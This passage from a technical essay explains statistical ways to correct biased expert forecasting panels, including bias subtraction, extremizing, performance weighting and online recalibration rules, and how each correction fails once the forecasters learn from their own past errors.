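| 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 55 |
| 40 | 70 |

The average bias is −22.5, so subtracting it turns a new forecast of 50 into 72.5. But the misses grow with the forecast, and the line that fits these points (α = 10, β = 1.5) turns 50 into 85. Real points would scatter around the line, and four of them would give only very rough estimates of α and β.

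A forecast of 70 would become 115, which is impossible on a test with 100 points. For percentages and probabilities, it's better to fit the line in log-odds. This gives the linear log-odds rule from the discussion of extremizing, with α in place of τ and β in place of d. An analyst who estimates an extremizing factor from past questions is already running this kind of regression.

### Panels whose members come and go

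Capistrán and Timmermann use the regression because constant turnover in surveys makes the best weights hard to estimate. Those weights depend on how each pair of forecasters' errors move together, but many pairs have never answered the same questions. From data on US inflation forecasts, they estimated that even a frequent participant who answers in one quarter has only an 84% chance of answering in the next. When they simulated such a panel, about a third of the time too few forecasters had long enough overlapping records to estimate the weights.

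Their estimator takes the plain average of whoever answered in each round, regresses past outcomes on those averages, and applies the fitted α and β to the latest average. It has only two parameters to estimate, however large the panel is, and the analyst never has to discard a forecast because its author is new. They also try a cautious variant that applies the correction only if, by a standard statistical criterion, it fits the past well enough to justify the two extra parameters. That variant beat the plain average on close to half of the 14 US economic series they studied.

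Besides correcting bias, the slope β adjusts for forecasts that move too much or too little. If forecasts contain random noise, their average swings more than it should, and the best β is below 1. In a simple case the authors work out, where each person's noise varies as much as the thing they're forecasting, β should be 0.8 for four forecasters and 0.95 for twenty. If forecasters are too timid instead, β will be above 1.

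The estimator is the best possible combination when people differ only in their individual biases, but not when some are also noisier than others, because it gives everyone the same weight. It also doesn't account for changes in who is on the panel. In the invented panel from earlier, the average forecast was for a rise of 10 points and the actual rise was 30. If the members who expected slow progress quit and the next average is 25, an analyst who adds 20 gets 45, when a repeat of last year's rise would be 30. Capistrán and Timmermann found very little evidence that people with poor records were more likely to leave.

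### Models that estimate bias and noise together

A more ambitious approach is to model how forecasters produce their answers and estimate the model's parts jointly. *Probability aggregation in time-series* does this for 2,365 people who forecast 166 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2013. As in the logit model behind extremizing, each question has a hidden log-odds that the full evidence would justify, and a forecaster reports it times a multiplier, plus random noise. People who give their own expertise the same rating, from 1 to 5, share a multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.5, someone who should say 80% says 67%. The hidden log-odds changes gradually from day to day, so the analyst can still use last week's forecasts from people who never came back. This helps because most people forecast a question only once.

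The forecasts alone can't show whether people are underconfident or the questions are really uncertain, because doubling every hidden log-odds and halving every multiplier would fit the forecasts equally well. The method therefore fixes one group's multiplier at 1, estimates everything else, and then chooses the overall scale that gives the best scores on resolved questions. All five groups were underconfident, the self-described experts least so.

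The model uses the same five multipliers for every question, partly because so few people claimed the highest level of expertise that some questions had hardly any of them. The authors suggest that a richer version could let the multipliers vary by person and question. An analyst who applied the current model to AI would have to assume that a group is equally timid about benchmark scores and about legislation.

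A multiplier also can't represent a panel whose forecasts are consistently too high or too low. If a panel gives 20% to milestones that AI keeps reaching, correcting for a multiplier of 0.5 lowers the forecast to 6%. And because the model treats people's noise as independent, it counts a mistake that everyone shares as information.

Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, allows for both of these things. His model gives each expert a bias, which it subtracts in log-odds, and includes the correlation between experts. For N equally good experts with correlation ρ, it measures how far each one's corrected log-odds is from the prior, and multiplies each distance by

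w = κ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where κ is 1 for an expert with the right amount of confidence, below 1 for an overconfident one and above 1 for a timid one. The weighted distances are then added to the prior's log-odds. Suppose the prior is 50%, κ is 1, and two unbiased experts say 70% and 80%. The combined forecast is 90% if they are independent and 76% if their correlation is 0.95.

The bias term can reverse a forecast. Suppose two independent experts both report 40%, and each has leaned low by 0.81 in log-odds on past questions. The correction moves each expert to 60%, which gives a combined forecast of 69%. Without the correction, the combined forecast would be 31%. But the general model, in which experts differ, requires many estimates. A panel of ten has 55 variances and covariances, which brings back the problem that produced the combination puzzle. Kahn suggests that analysts with little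 data could set some of the values by judgement.

### What each method holds fixed

Weights depend on how forecasters compare with each other, so inverse-MSE weights don't change if everyone's errors halve. But weighting relies on the ranking persisting, which it does only partly. Budescu and Chen studied 76 regular forecasters of euro-area inflation. Twenty were reliably good, improving the crowd's forecast 92% of the time. Another fifteen helped the crowd in most quarters even though they scored worse themselves than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Their contributions followed a pattern over time, with some starting badly and improving and others doing the reverse. Rankings didn't carry over well between subjects either, as 41% of the forecasters helped the crowd on inflation or economic growth but not both.

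Bias subtraction requires the size and sign of the group's bias to stay the same or, in the regression, α and β. It doesn't require a stable ranking of forecasters, and Capistrán and Timmermann's version can be used without knowing who the forecasters are. Kahn's model requires a stable ranking and stable biases, along with a stable correlation between experts. The geopolitical model requires each group's underconfidence to stay the same even as the questions change.

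## What happens to each correction when forecasters learn

Bias subtraction is the easiest correction to start with, because one number can describe how much a panel has learned. Suppose a panel forecast that AI would gain 10 points on a benchmark and it gained 30, so the bias b was −20. Before the next round, the panellists look at their errors and remove a share λ (lambda) of the bias. This self-correction share is 0 if they change nothing and 1 if they fix the whole error. Their next forecast has a bias of (1 − λ) × b. If λ is 0.25, they raise their forecast by 5 points and are still 15 too low.

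The analyst carries forward a share k of the old bias, which here means adding 20k points to the new forecast. The error that remains is

−20(1 − λ) + 20k = 20(k + λ − 1)

An analyst who adds the full 20 points (k = 1) ends up with an error of 20λ points. The error is zero if the panellists learned nothing (λ = 0). If they corrected the whole bias themselves (λ = 1), the adjusted forecast is 20 points too high, as far off as last year's forecast but in the other direction.

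### How much of an old bias to carry forward

The correction is worth making only if it leaves a smaller error than doing nothing, which would leave the forecast 20(1 − λ) points too low. Raising k from zero shrinks this error until k reaches 1 − λ, where it disappears. Beyond that the forecast is too high, and at k = 2(1 − λ) it is as far above the truth as it would have been below without any correction. So the correction helps only if k is less than 2(1 − λ), which is the same as

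λ < 1 − k/2

Carrying forward the whole bias therefore helps only if the panel has removed less than half of it. Carrying forward half the bias is safer, because it helps as long as the panel has removed less than three quarters. The table gives the error in points for different combinations.

| Share the panel removed (λ) | No correction | Half the old bias (k = 0.5) | All of it (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
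| 0 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −15 | −5 | +5 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| 0.75 | −5 | +5 | +15 |
| 1 | 0 | +10 | +20 |

The analyst usually doesn't know λ. If 0 and 1 seem equally likely, doing nothing and adding 20 each have an even chance of being exactly right and an even chance of missing by 20, so both have an expected squared error of 200. Adding 10 misses by 10 either way, for a squared error of 100. In general, the k with the lowest expected squared error is 1 minus the analyst's expected value of λ.

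Uncertainty about the old bias lowers the best k further. If the true bias is −20 and the analyst's estimate of it has a standard error of 10, the best k is 0.8 × (1 − λ). In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2026) found that adding the full recent bias to US inflation forecasts raised the typical error by 6% to 25%, while the effect of adding half ranged from a 4% lower error to a 7% higher one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

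A longer record doesn't always help. A panel that starts with a bias of −20 points and halves it every round will have biases of −10, −5 and −2.5 in the next three rounds. An analyst who subtracts the average of the first three biases from the fourth forecast raises it by 11.7 points, so a forecast that was 2.5 points too low becomes 9.2 points too high.

### When the pace of progress changes too

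Panellists who fix last year's error can still be wrong if AI progress speeds up. Suppose the benchmark gains g points more this year than last year and nobody foresees it. The panel's new bias is −20(1 − λ) − g, and the best share to carry forward becomes

k = 1 − λ + g/20

If λ is 1 and g is 20, the panel forecasts 30, the actual gain is 50, and the bias is −20 again. Adding the full 20 points is right, even though the panellists learned everything they could from last year's result. A slowdown has the opposite effect. If λ is 0.5 and the gain is 10 points smaller than last year, the panel forecasts 20 and the actual gain is also 20, so any correction makes the forecast worse.

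Two years of the same bias can therefore come from very different panels. One panel might forecast a gain of 10 points both years while the benchmark gains 30 both years. Another might forecast 10 and then 30 while the benchmark gains 30 and then 50. If the yearly gain then stays the same in the third year, the stubborn panel will forecast 10 again and be 20 too low, while the learning panel will forecast 50 and be right. An analyst who knows only the biases will add 20 to both forecasts. For the learning panel, this assumes that the yearly gain will keep growing by 20 points. That may be reasonable, but it is an assumption about AI progress rather than the panellists' habits.

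### Extremizing twice

An extremizing factor multiplies the log-odds, so it also multiplies any adjustment the forecasters have already made. Suppose a factor of 2 is right for a panel whose average is 70%, with a baseline of 50%. The corrected forecast is 84.5%. The panellists then learn that averages are too timid, and each multiplies their own log-odds by 1.5. Their average rises to 78.1%. If the analyst still applies a factor of 2, the result is 92.7% instead of 84.5%.

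Together, the forecasters and the analyst applied a factor of 3 where the evidence justified 2. The analyst should have used 2/1.5, or 1.33. The forecast of 92.7% leaves a 7.3% chance that the event won't happen, less than half the 15.5% that the evidence supports. Even the uncorrected 78.1% would have been closer to the correct forecast of 84.5%.

Here, extremizing starts to do harm after less learning than bias subtraction does. These panellists had closed half of the gap in log-odds, and at that point subtracting the full bias would neither help nor hurt. Extremizing by a factor of 2 does harm once they have closed more than a third of the gap, because it also doubles the adjustment they have already made.

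Panellists who want their own forecasts to be accurate have no reason to go beyond their evidence, so few may extremize on purpose. But talking to each other can have the same effect. If each learns some of what the others know, each can justifiably move from 70% to 78%, leaving less underconfidence for the analyst to correct.

A regression on past forecasts has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the line with α = 10 and β = 1.5 turned a forecast of 50 into 85. Panellists who have learned to make this correction themselves will report 85, and the analyst will then turn that into 137.5 on a test with a maximum score of 100.

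More elaborate models can fail in a way that is harder to notice. The model in *Probability aggregation in time-series* holds each group's timidity fixed. If a group with a multiplier of 0.5 stops being timid and says 80% when the evidence justifies it, the model still corrects for timidity and estimates about 94%. Because the model allows only the event's probability to change over time, an analyst would probably conclude that the event had become more likely, when the forecasters had only become more confident.

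### Weights that favour the wrong person

Suppose Carla's past forecasts missed by 5 points and Dan's by 15. Inverse-MSE weighting gives Carla 0.9 of the weight and Dan 0.1. Dan then studies his errors and cuts them to 4 points, while Carla keeps projecting a trend that no longer holds, and her error grows to 10. If both forecasts are too low, the weighted forecast is off by 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 points, compared with 7 for a plain average. If one is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel, and the plain average misses by only 3 points, compared with 8.6 for the weighted forecast.

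As long as both forecasters err in the same direction and Carla remains even slightly more accurate, the old weights beat a plain average. The main risk is that the ranking reverses, which becomes more likely if the people with the worst records correct the most.

Budescu and Chen's contribution weights are more fragile, because a person's contribution depends on what everyone else says. In the earlier example, one panellist said 70% and had a contribution of +15, while the four who said 20% had negative contributions. If the four learn and also say 70%, the first panellist no longer adds anything. But an analyst using the old contributions will still drop the four and rely entirely on the first.

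New weights can also make an old recalibration wrong. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that a weighted average's flaws change when its weights do, and that a correction estimated only once fits the average flaw over the sample. If Carla and Dan are each calibrated and the weights go from 50/50 to 90/10, the combined forecast is close to Carla's alone and needs little adjustment. An analyst who updates the weights every year but keeps the old extremizing factor will make the combined forecast too extreme.

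### Scores that describe an earlier panel

A question that a panel answered in 2022 and that resolved in 2025 shows the panel's bias in 2022, and its members have since had three years to change their minds. If they removed 30% of their bias each year, 34% of it remains, so a bias of −20 points has shrunk to −6.9. An analyst who knows the yearly rate but overlooks the delay will set k at 0.7 and add 14 points, making the forecast 7.1 points too high, which is slightly worse than no correction. The correct k after n years is (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the share of bias removed each year.

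The panellists may learn before the question resolves. Someone who forecast in 2022 that a benchmark score would reach 50 by 2025, and saw it pass 60 in 2023, knew by then that they had been too cautious. An analyst who waits until 2025 to compute the bias is using older information than the panellists. But when a statistics agency publishes a figure long after the fact, such as one for productivity, the panellists and the analyst learn about the error at the same time, so most of the bias may remain when the analyst corrects for it.

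Short-run questions give more recent scores, but those scores measure only short-run bias. Even the newest measurement of a panel's bias on three-year questions comes from forecasts that are at least three years old.

### When panellists read the correction

Panellists can also learn from the analyst. Suppose the analyst publishes the correction before the next round, and panellists who would otherwise have changed nothing raise their forecasts by half of it. If their forecasts are 20 points too low and the analyst publishes a correction of 20, they raise them by 10, the analyst adds 20, and the result is 10 too high. The analyst should publish 13.3 instead, because the panellists will add the other 6.7. If they raise their forecasts by a share m of whatever the analyst publishes, the best k is 1/(1 + m).

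Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the use of large statistical models to compare government policies. The models described how people had behaved under past policies, and analysts assumed that people would behave the same way under new ones. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, here the tendency of output to rise with inflation. In his account, producers see the price of their own goods rise, can't tell how much other prices are rising too, and produce more. As long as average inflation stays about the same, the data show a steady trade-off between inflation and output. But output responds only to inflation that people didn't expect, so a government that raises inflation permanently gets no lasting gain in output once people expect it.

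Corrections to a panel's forecasts can fail in the same way, because the analyst estimates them from answers people gave before anyone was correcting their forecasts.

Lucas thought that adjusting for recent errors could improve forecasts. Economic forecasters of his time often shifted the intercept of an equation by its average recent error, which is bias subtraction. He thought this explained why the forecasts of the Wharton model, a leading model of the US economy, were better than its published equations alone would have produced. An equation doesn't change in response to its own errors, so λ stays at zero until somebody revises it. Lucas also expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, which lets a method that tracks recent errors do well over short periods. Over longer periods, he warned, ignoring the causes of the drift leads to large errors. Some announcements change behaviour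 at once, and his example was an income tax surcharge that the government says is temporary.

Robert Lucas recommended that governments follow announced rules, because outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only if both expect the same policy. Before each round, a panel's organisers could likewise explain how they will correct the median and that they will publish the raw figure beside the corrected one. After enough rounds under one rule, an analyst could estimate how much the panellists adjust in response, but quietly changing the rule every year would leave too little data to do this.

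Panellists might also try to cancel the correction. Someone who thinks the benchmark will gain 30 points, and wants the published forecast to match, can answer 10 if they expect the analyst to add 20. The old bias will seem to persist and the correction will seem to work until the analyst drops it. Paying panellists for the accuracy of their own answers, as LEAP partly does, discourages this because they would expect to earn less by misreporting.

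Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) consider forecasts that policymakers act on in ways that affect the outcome. If the forecaster is unsure how policymakers will react, the best forecast can be biased, even if the forecaster only wants to minimise squared error. So a past bias is not always a mistake that needs correcting.

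Forecasts of AI risk can also look biased because people act on them. Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance of a serious AI-related accident, the government tightens its rules in response, and the risk falls to 10%. Over many such forecasts, the panel will look 20 points too pessimistic. An analyst who subtracts 20 points from the next warning may remove the government's reason to act.

### Why a rational forecaster expects no bias

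In theory, λ should be 1 for anyone who reasons consistently and gets quick feedback. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid imagines a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day, and always knows how the earlier forecasts turned out. He proves that if the forecaster is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability and change with new information as those laws require, they must expect to be well calibrated in the long run.

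The proof uses the gap between each day's outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) and the forecast. The forecaster must expect this gap to be zero on average, given everything they knew at the time, because otherwise they would have given a different probability. They therefore can't use old gaps to predict the next one. The gaps tend to cancel, and their average shrinks towards zero over time. The same is true for any infinite subset of days, if each day is chosen using only what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. Examples are all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a rainy one.

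By this argument, a coherent panellist whose forecasts have been 20 points too low would already have added those 20 points to the next forecast, and the analyst would have nothing to add. Dawid concludes that forecasters who recalibrate their own forecasts in this setting are incoherent, because each new forecast already takes the past record into account.

The theorem is about what forecasters believe about themselves, and those beliefs can be wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane mentions a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and will soon be badly wrong. Dawid thought the theorem exposed a weakness in the theory of coherence, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and no realistic one would be certain that they were. He thought people with clear evidence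 of miscalibration had to change their forecasts, perhaps by recalibrating them, although the theory has no place for this. He doubted that any coherent way of forecasting could avoid the problem altogether, but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) later proved that none can.

Even a forecaster who learns may correct only their overall bias. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who assumes that rain on one day has no bearing on rain the next, and so gives a probability close to the share of rainy days so far. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of the days after a rainy one. The forecaster settles at about 50%, which is right on average but about 30 points too low after a rainy day. More data won't help, because the forecaster assumes there is no such pattern. A panel could likewise become well calibrated overall on AI questions but still forecast too low on one kind of benchmark.

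Forecasters of AI also lack the daily feedback in Dawid's setting. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without it, coherent forecasters can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they think the events are independent, and AI milestones are not. Suppose a panel thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast, which would bring all of twenty milestones, or slow, which would bring none. It reasonably gives each milestone a 50% chance, but its bias will turn out to be −50 points if progress is fast and +50 points if it is slow. If progress is fast, the panellists will see that too, and an analyst who adds 50 points to their next forecasts will be correcting an error they have stopped making.

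But rational forecasters can also stay biased for decades. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, simulated rational forecasters of US interest rates who updated their beliefs with every new figure. The simulated forecasters began in 1951 expecting rates to be fairly stable, as most of American history up to then suggested. Rates then rose and fell by far more than they had before, and the simulated forecasts for 1980 onwards had the same kinds of bias as those of real professionals. Quarterly movements contain little information about the long run, so several views of it fit the data about equally well. In a further simulation, forecasters who had the right kind of model and only had to learn its settings were still far from the truth after 70 years.

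Forecasters learn much faster when a pattern repeats regularly, as the seasons do. A panel may therefore remove most of its bias about next year's benchmark scores, because results come out constantly, while barely changing its view of how fast AI will progress over twenty years. A lasting bias may also have been unavoidable, since Farmer and colleagues found that starting with no particular expectations would not have made forecast errors appreciably smaller.

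### Measuring what forecasters have already corrected

The easiest way to estimate λ is to ask panellists, along with each forecast, what they would have answered if they had ignored their earlier errors. If the average forecast is 22 and the average answer to this question is 10, the panel has removed 12 of the 20 points of bias. Then λ is 0.6 and the analyst should add the remaining 8.

The question has to distinguish self-correction from responses to news. A panellist who raises a forecast because a strong new model has come out may still tend to guess too low. If the analyst counts that increase as self-correction, they will overestimate λ and correct the forecasts too little.

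The British government has used a similar approach for public projects, whose planners tend to underestimate costs. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* tells planners to start with the highest typical adjustment for optimism, then reduce it by a "mitigation factor" between 0 and 1 that reflects how well they have managed the causes. In the simplest case, a factor of 0.25 would cut an adjustment of 40% to 30%. This factor is much like a self-reported λ, and it is easy to abuse. An LSE blog post argues that on the high-speed railway HS2 the government used its risk-management plans to justify cancelling the adjustment, which let the optimism back in. Panellists have less to gain than railway planners, but they may sincerely believe they have corrected more than they have.

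If the same people forecast repeatedly, an analyst can measure their adjustments directly. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, did this with finance chiefs who gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the next year's US stock market return. The ranges that missed were 12.3 percentage points wide on average, and the executives who gave them widened their next range by 2.0 points. Past returns implied a width of about 41 points, so this closed roughly 7% of the gap. The response also faded, from 3.0 points after a person's first miss to nothing by the ninth, so a λ estimated from a panel's early rounds may be too high for later ones. The executives whose ranges were worst at the start adjusted the least, which is somewhat reassuring for analysts who weight forecasters by track record.

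A randomised experiment could show how much a particular kind of feedback adds. The organisers would show a random half of the panel a scorecard of its past errors and ask everyone the same new question. Suppose the panel's forecasts used to be 20 points too low, and the group with scorecards now averages 26 while the other group averages 18. The scorecard has removed an extra 8 points, or 0.4 of the old bias. The organisers can't tell how much the other group had learned on its own until the question resolves. If the answer is 30, that group was still 12 points too low, so its λ was 0.4 and the scorecard group's was 0.8.

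*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews studies of this type in economics and discusses the problem that participants may give the answers they think the researchers want. A forecast raised to please the organisers still needs less correction this round, but the effect may be gone by the next. Panellists could also share their scorecards with the other group, which would make the measured difference between the groups too small.

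LEAP's organisers already plan to show panellists their past performance, so they would only need to randomise who sees it first to measure its effect on λ. With 339 experts split into two groups and a standard deviation of 25 points in individual answers, they could estimate that effect from a single question with a margin of error of about ±0.27, enough to tell a large effect from none.

Withholding scorecards deprives forecasters of feedback that could improve their forecasts. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, argue that prompt and unambiguous feedback is better than adjusting people's answers afterwards, partly because a fixed adjustment can shift forecasts in the wrong direction. People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, so an adjustment estimated on one kind of set can make forecasts on the other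 worse. The organisers could limit the loss of feedback by giving the second group its scorecards one round later.

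## Correction rules that keep updating

An analyst who can't measure how much panellists have already corrected their own biases can re-estimate the correction each time answers come in. Statisticians call this method "online", meaning that each forecast uses only the answers known at the time.

### Discounting old errors

The simplest online method averages past errors but gives older ones less weight. The analyst picks a discount factor between 0 and 1, and each error's weight shrinks by that factor every round. With a factor of 0.9, the latest error has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. An error loses half its weight after one half-life:

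half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(discount factor)

This is 6.6 rounds for a factor of 0.9 and one round for a factor of 0.5.

A short half-life follows changes quickly but relies on few observations. Suppose each round measures the bias with a standard error of 10 points. After many rounds, the estimate's standard error is 5.8 points with a factor of 0.5 and 2.3 points with a factor of 0.9. But if the bias is moving by 2 points a round, the estimate trails it by 4 points with a factor of 0.5 and by 20 with a factor of 0.9. If the bias moves by only 0.2 points a round, the lags are 0.4 and 2 points, and the longer half-life is more accurate.

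The table shows the error that remains in each forecast from the earlier panel that starts 20 points too low and halves its bias each round. The full-history rule adds back the average of all the panel's past misses. The discounted rule does the same with a discount factor of 0.5. The last column shows the discounted rule when each answer arrives a round late.

| Round | No correction | Full history | Discounted | Discounted, late answers |
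|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | −10 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| 3 | −5 | +10 | +8.3 | +15 |
| 4 | −2.5 | +9.2 | +6.1 | +10.8 |
| 5 | −1.3 | +8.1 | +4.1 | +7.3 |
| 6 | −0.6 | +7.1 | +2.6 | +4.7 |

From the second round on, the average miss is 3.9 points with no correction, 6.2 with the discounted rule and 8.9 with the full history. Discounting does less harm than using the full history, but any average of past misses overshoots because even the latest miss is twice the size of the next one.

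The discounted rule is still useful as protection against a bias that persists. If the panel had learned nothing, the rule would have been exactly right from the second round on, while the raw forecast would have missed by 20 points every time. If the bias halves, the rule adds 2.3 points of error a round. If those are the only two possibilities, the rule is worth using when the chance that the bias persists is above about one in ten.

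An analyst could also estimate the shrinkage itself. Biases of −20 and −10 suggest that the next will be −5, which is correct in this example. But with a standard error of 10 points on each measurement, the first two could easily have come out as −15 and −15, which would suggest no learning.

### Treating the bias as a moving quantity

A Bayesian analyst starts with a belief about the bias, updates it after each answer, and then widens the uncertainty because the bias may have moved since. Suppose the analyst expects no bias, give or take 10 points, and the first round shows a bias of −20, also give or take 10. The two are equally reliable, so the new estimate is their average, −10, and its variance falls from 100 to 50. Before the next round, the analyst doubles the variance back to 100 to allow for drift. Each new miss therefore gets half the weight in the updated estimate, as it eventually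 does with a discount factor of 0.5.

The difference is the starting belief, which stops the analyst from adding back the whole first miss. In the run above, this method leaves errors of 0, 5, 5, 3.8 and 2.5 points in rounds two to six, an average of 3.3, which is slightly better than no correction. If the analyst expects panellists to learn, they can also shrink the estimated bias towards zero between rounds.

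Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, give each forecaster a separate bias that changes over time. Their model also tracks how closely the forecasters move together, and can give less weight to a forecast that could be predicted from the others. They use discount factors of 0.975 for the biases and 0.99 for the dependence, which correspond to half-lives of about 27 and 69 trading days. On a panel surveyed monthly, a discount factor of 0.975 would give a half-life of more than two years.

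A test of the method on the price of the euro over the last 100 trading days of 2016 combined four statistical models. The method's forecasts were about as accurate as a plain average of the four models, which had a typical error 0.2% smaller. The models adapted quickly and had no obvious bias, so there was little to correct. The method also relies heavily on the analyst's starting beliefs, because the outcomes give only indirect evidence about the biases.

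### Returning weight to forecasters who did badly

Weights on people can adapt too. Fixed weights fail when the ranking of forecasters reverses, and Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed the fixed-share rule for situations in which different experts are best at different times. After each answer, the analyst first multiplies every forecaster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is that forecaster's score on the question and η sets how strongly scores matter, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Then everyone gives up a fraction s of their weight, and the analyst divides it equally among all N forecasters:

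new weight = (1 − s) × updated weight + s/N

Suppose Eva is better than Finn for ten rounds, and each round doubles her weight relative to his. Without sharing, she ends up with 1,024 times his weight. If Finn then becomes the better forecaster by the same margin, he needs ten rounds to match her weight. With s = 10%, he still has 9.5% of the weight after Eva's ten good rounds, and his weight passes hers in three. The drawback is that the analyst gives Finn nearly a tenth of the weight while Eva is better.

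In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet treats s as the probability that the best forecaster changes from one round to the next, which makes fixed share a form of Bayesian updating. He also shows how to tune s automatically.

Theorists judge these rules by regret, the extra loss compared with a benchmark chosen with hindsight. They compare rules without sharing to the best single forecaster over the whole record, and rules with sharing to someone who always followed the best forecaster of each period. According to Herbster and Warmuth, if the best of N forecasters changes k times over T questions, the extra loss grows in proportion to k ln N + k ln(T/k). In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) prove a similar bound relative to the best forecaster in any stretch of questions of a chosen length.

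They also discuss guarantees that count recent losses more than old ones. These are informative only if the total weight on past losses grows without limit. With a constant discount factor of 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, so an analyst never gathers enough evidence for a long-run guarantee.

Reweighting forecasters cannot fix an error they all share. But the "experts" in fixed share can be methods instead of people. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) applies the rule to choosing how much past data an investment method should use. An analyst could use it to weight three versions of one panel's forecast: uncorrected, corrected with the full history, and corrected with discounting. If the panel starts learning faster, the rule shifts weight towards the uncorrected version.

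### Refitting the slope and intercept

Machine learning researchers call the linear log-odds rule, logit(p*) = τ + d × logit(p), Platt scaling. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) update d and τ after every outcome, moving them in the direction that would have reduced the log loss. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a 50% forecast always scores 0.69, and a 99% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 4.6.

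They guarantee that the total loss will exceed that of the best single pair of d and τ, chosen with hindsight from a limited range, by at most an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. This holds for any sequence of events, including one with drift, but the benchmark is one pair for the whole period. If a panel was timid for two years and well calibrated for the next two, the best single pair is a compromise that fits neither period, and the guarantee is only that the analyst will do about as well as that compromise.

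The method performed better in tests than its guarantee required. In one test, Gupta and Ramdas sorted 12,000 bank customers roughly by age, trained a model on the first 1,000 to predict who would open a deposit account, and recalibrated its predictions for the rest. Online Platt scaling was better calibrated than a single fit and slightly better than a fit updated at intervals. In a simulation with 6,000 points, the original model's predictions eventually became inversely related to the outcomes, and the updated slope reversed them.

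### Calibeating

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a way to correct forecasts without assuming any particular formula. The method starts from the fact that a Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each stated probability is from how often events given that probability happened. The refinement score measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Changing every 70% forecast to 40% affects only the calibration score.

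Foster and Hart's rule replaces each forecast with the share of events that happened when the forecaster gave that number in the past. If a panel has said 20% ten times and five of those events happened, the corrected forecast is 50%. In the long run, the corrected forecasts' Brier score is lower than the panel's by at least the panel's calibration score, whatever the events turn out to be. This is at least as good as replacing each number with the best single value chosen in hindsight. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that beating a forecaster by this margin under the Brier score doesn't always carry over to other scoring rules, though this rule's guarantee does carry over to a broad class of them.

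This guarantee can hold even while the correction makes current forecasts worse. Suppose a panel forecasts 30% on many questions in each of two years. In the first year 70% of the events happen, but the panel then learns, and in the second year 30% happen. Over the two years, the rule cuts the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.25, as guaranteed. But in the second year alone it raises the score from 0.21 to 0.29, because the panel's first-year errors still dominate the average.

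### The guarantees on a panel's record

Each guarantee allows some extra loss per question over its benchmark. The table gives this allowance for different numbers of resolved questions. For fixed share, it assumes ten forecasters and two changes in which one is best; for online Platt scaling, a range that includes doubling the log-odds; and for calibeating, ten different stated probabilities. The last column gives the loss from always forecasting 50%.

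| Method | 100 questions | 1,000 | 10,000 | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share (squared error) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Online Platt scaling (log loss) | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Calibeating (squared error) | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

With 100 questions, all three allowances are larger than the loss from always saying 50%, so the guarantees are not useful. A panel with ten questions resolving each month would need more than eight years to reach 1,000. The allowances are worst-case figures, and the rules will usually do much better, but an analyst with a short record has to test whether they do or hope so.

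The guarantees hold for any sequence of events, even when the questions are correlated, but correlation makes the benchmark less meaningful. If one strong model reaches twenty milestones in the same month, the best correction in hindsight is to raise every forecast to nearly 100%, which is a poor guide for forecasting the next twenty.

### When answers arrive late

In the earlier run, a delay of one round raised the discounted rule's average miss from 6.2 to 9.6 points, because the analyst was correcting for the panel as it had been two rounds earlier.

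In *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) split the regret of such methods into a part due to learning, which would exist without delay, and a part caused by delay. The second part grows with the square root of the total delay. Suppose a panel answers ten questions a month for five years and each takes a year to resolve. Each outcome then arrives 120 questions late, for a total delay of 72,000 over 600 questions. The square root of that is about 268. The learning part usually scales with the square root of the number of questions, which is about 24 here.

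Farina and Perdomo's *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) extends calibration guarantees to cases where answers arrive late. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be right on average within many overlapping groups of questions, such as those about coding or those with forecasts above 80%. The paper shows how to turn any learning method that tolerates delay into a multicalibrated forecaster. The total error in each group then grows more slowly than the number of questions, so the guarantee is again about long records.

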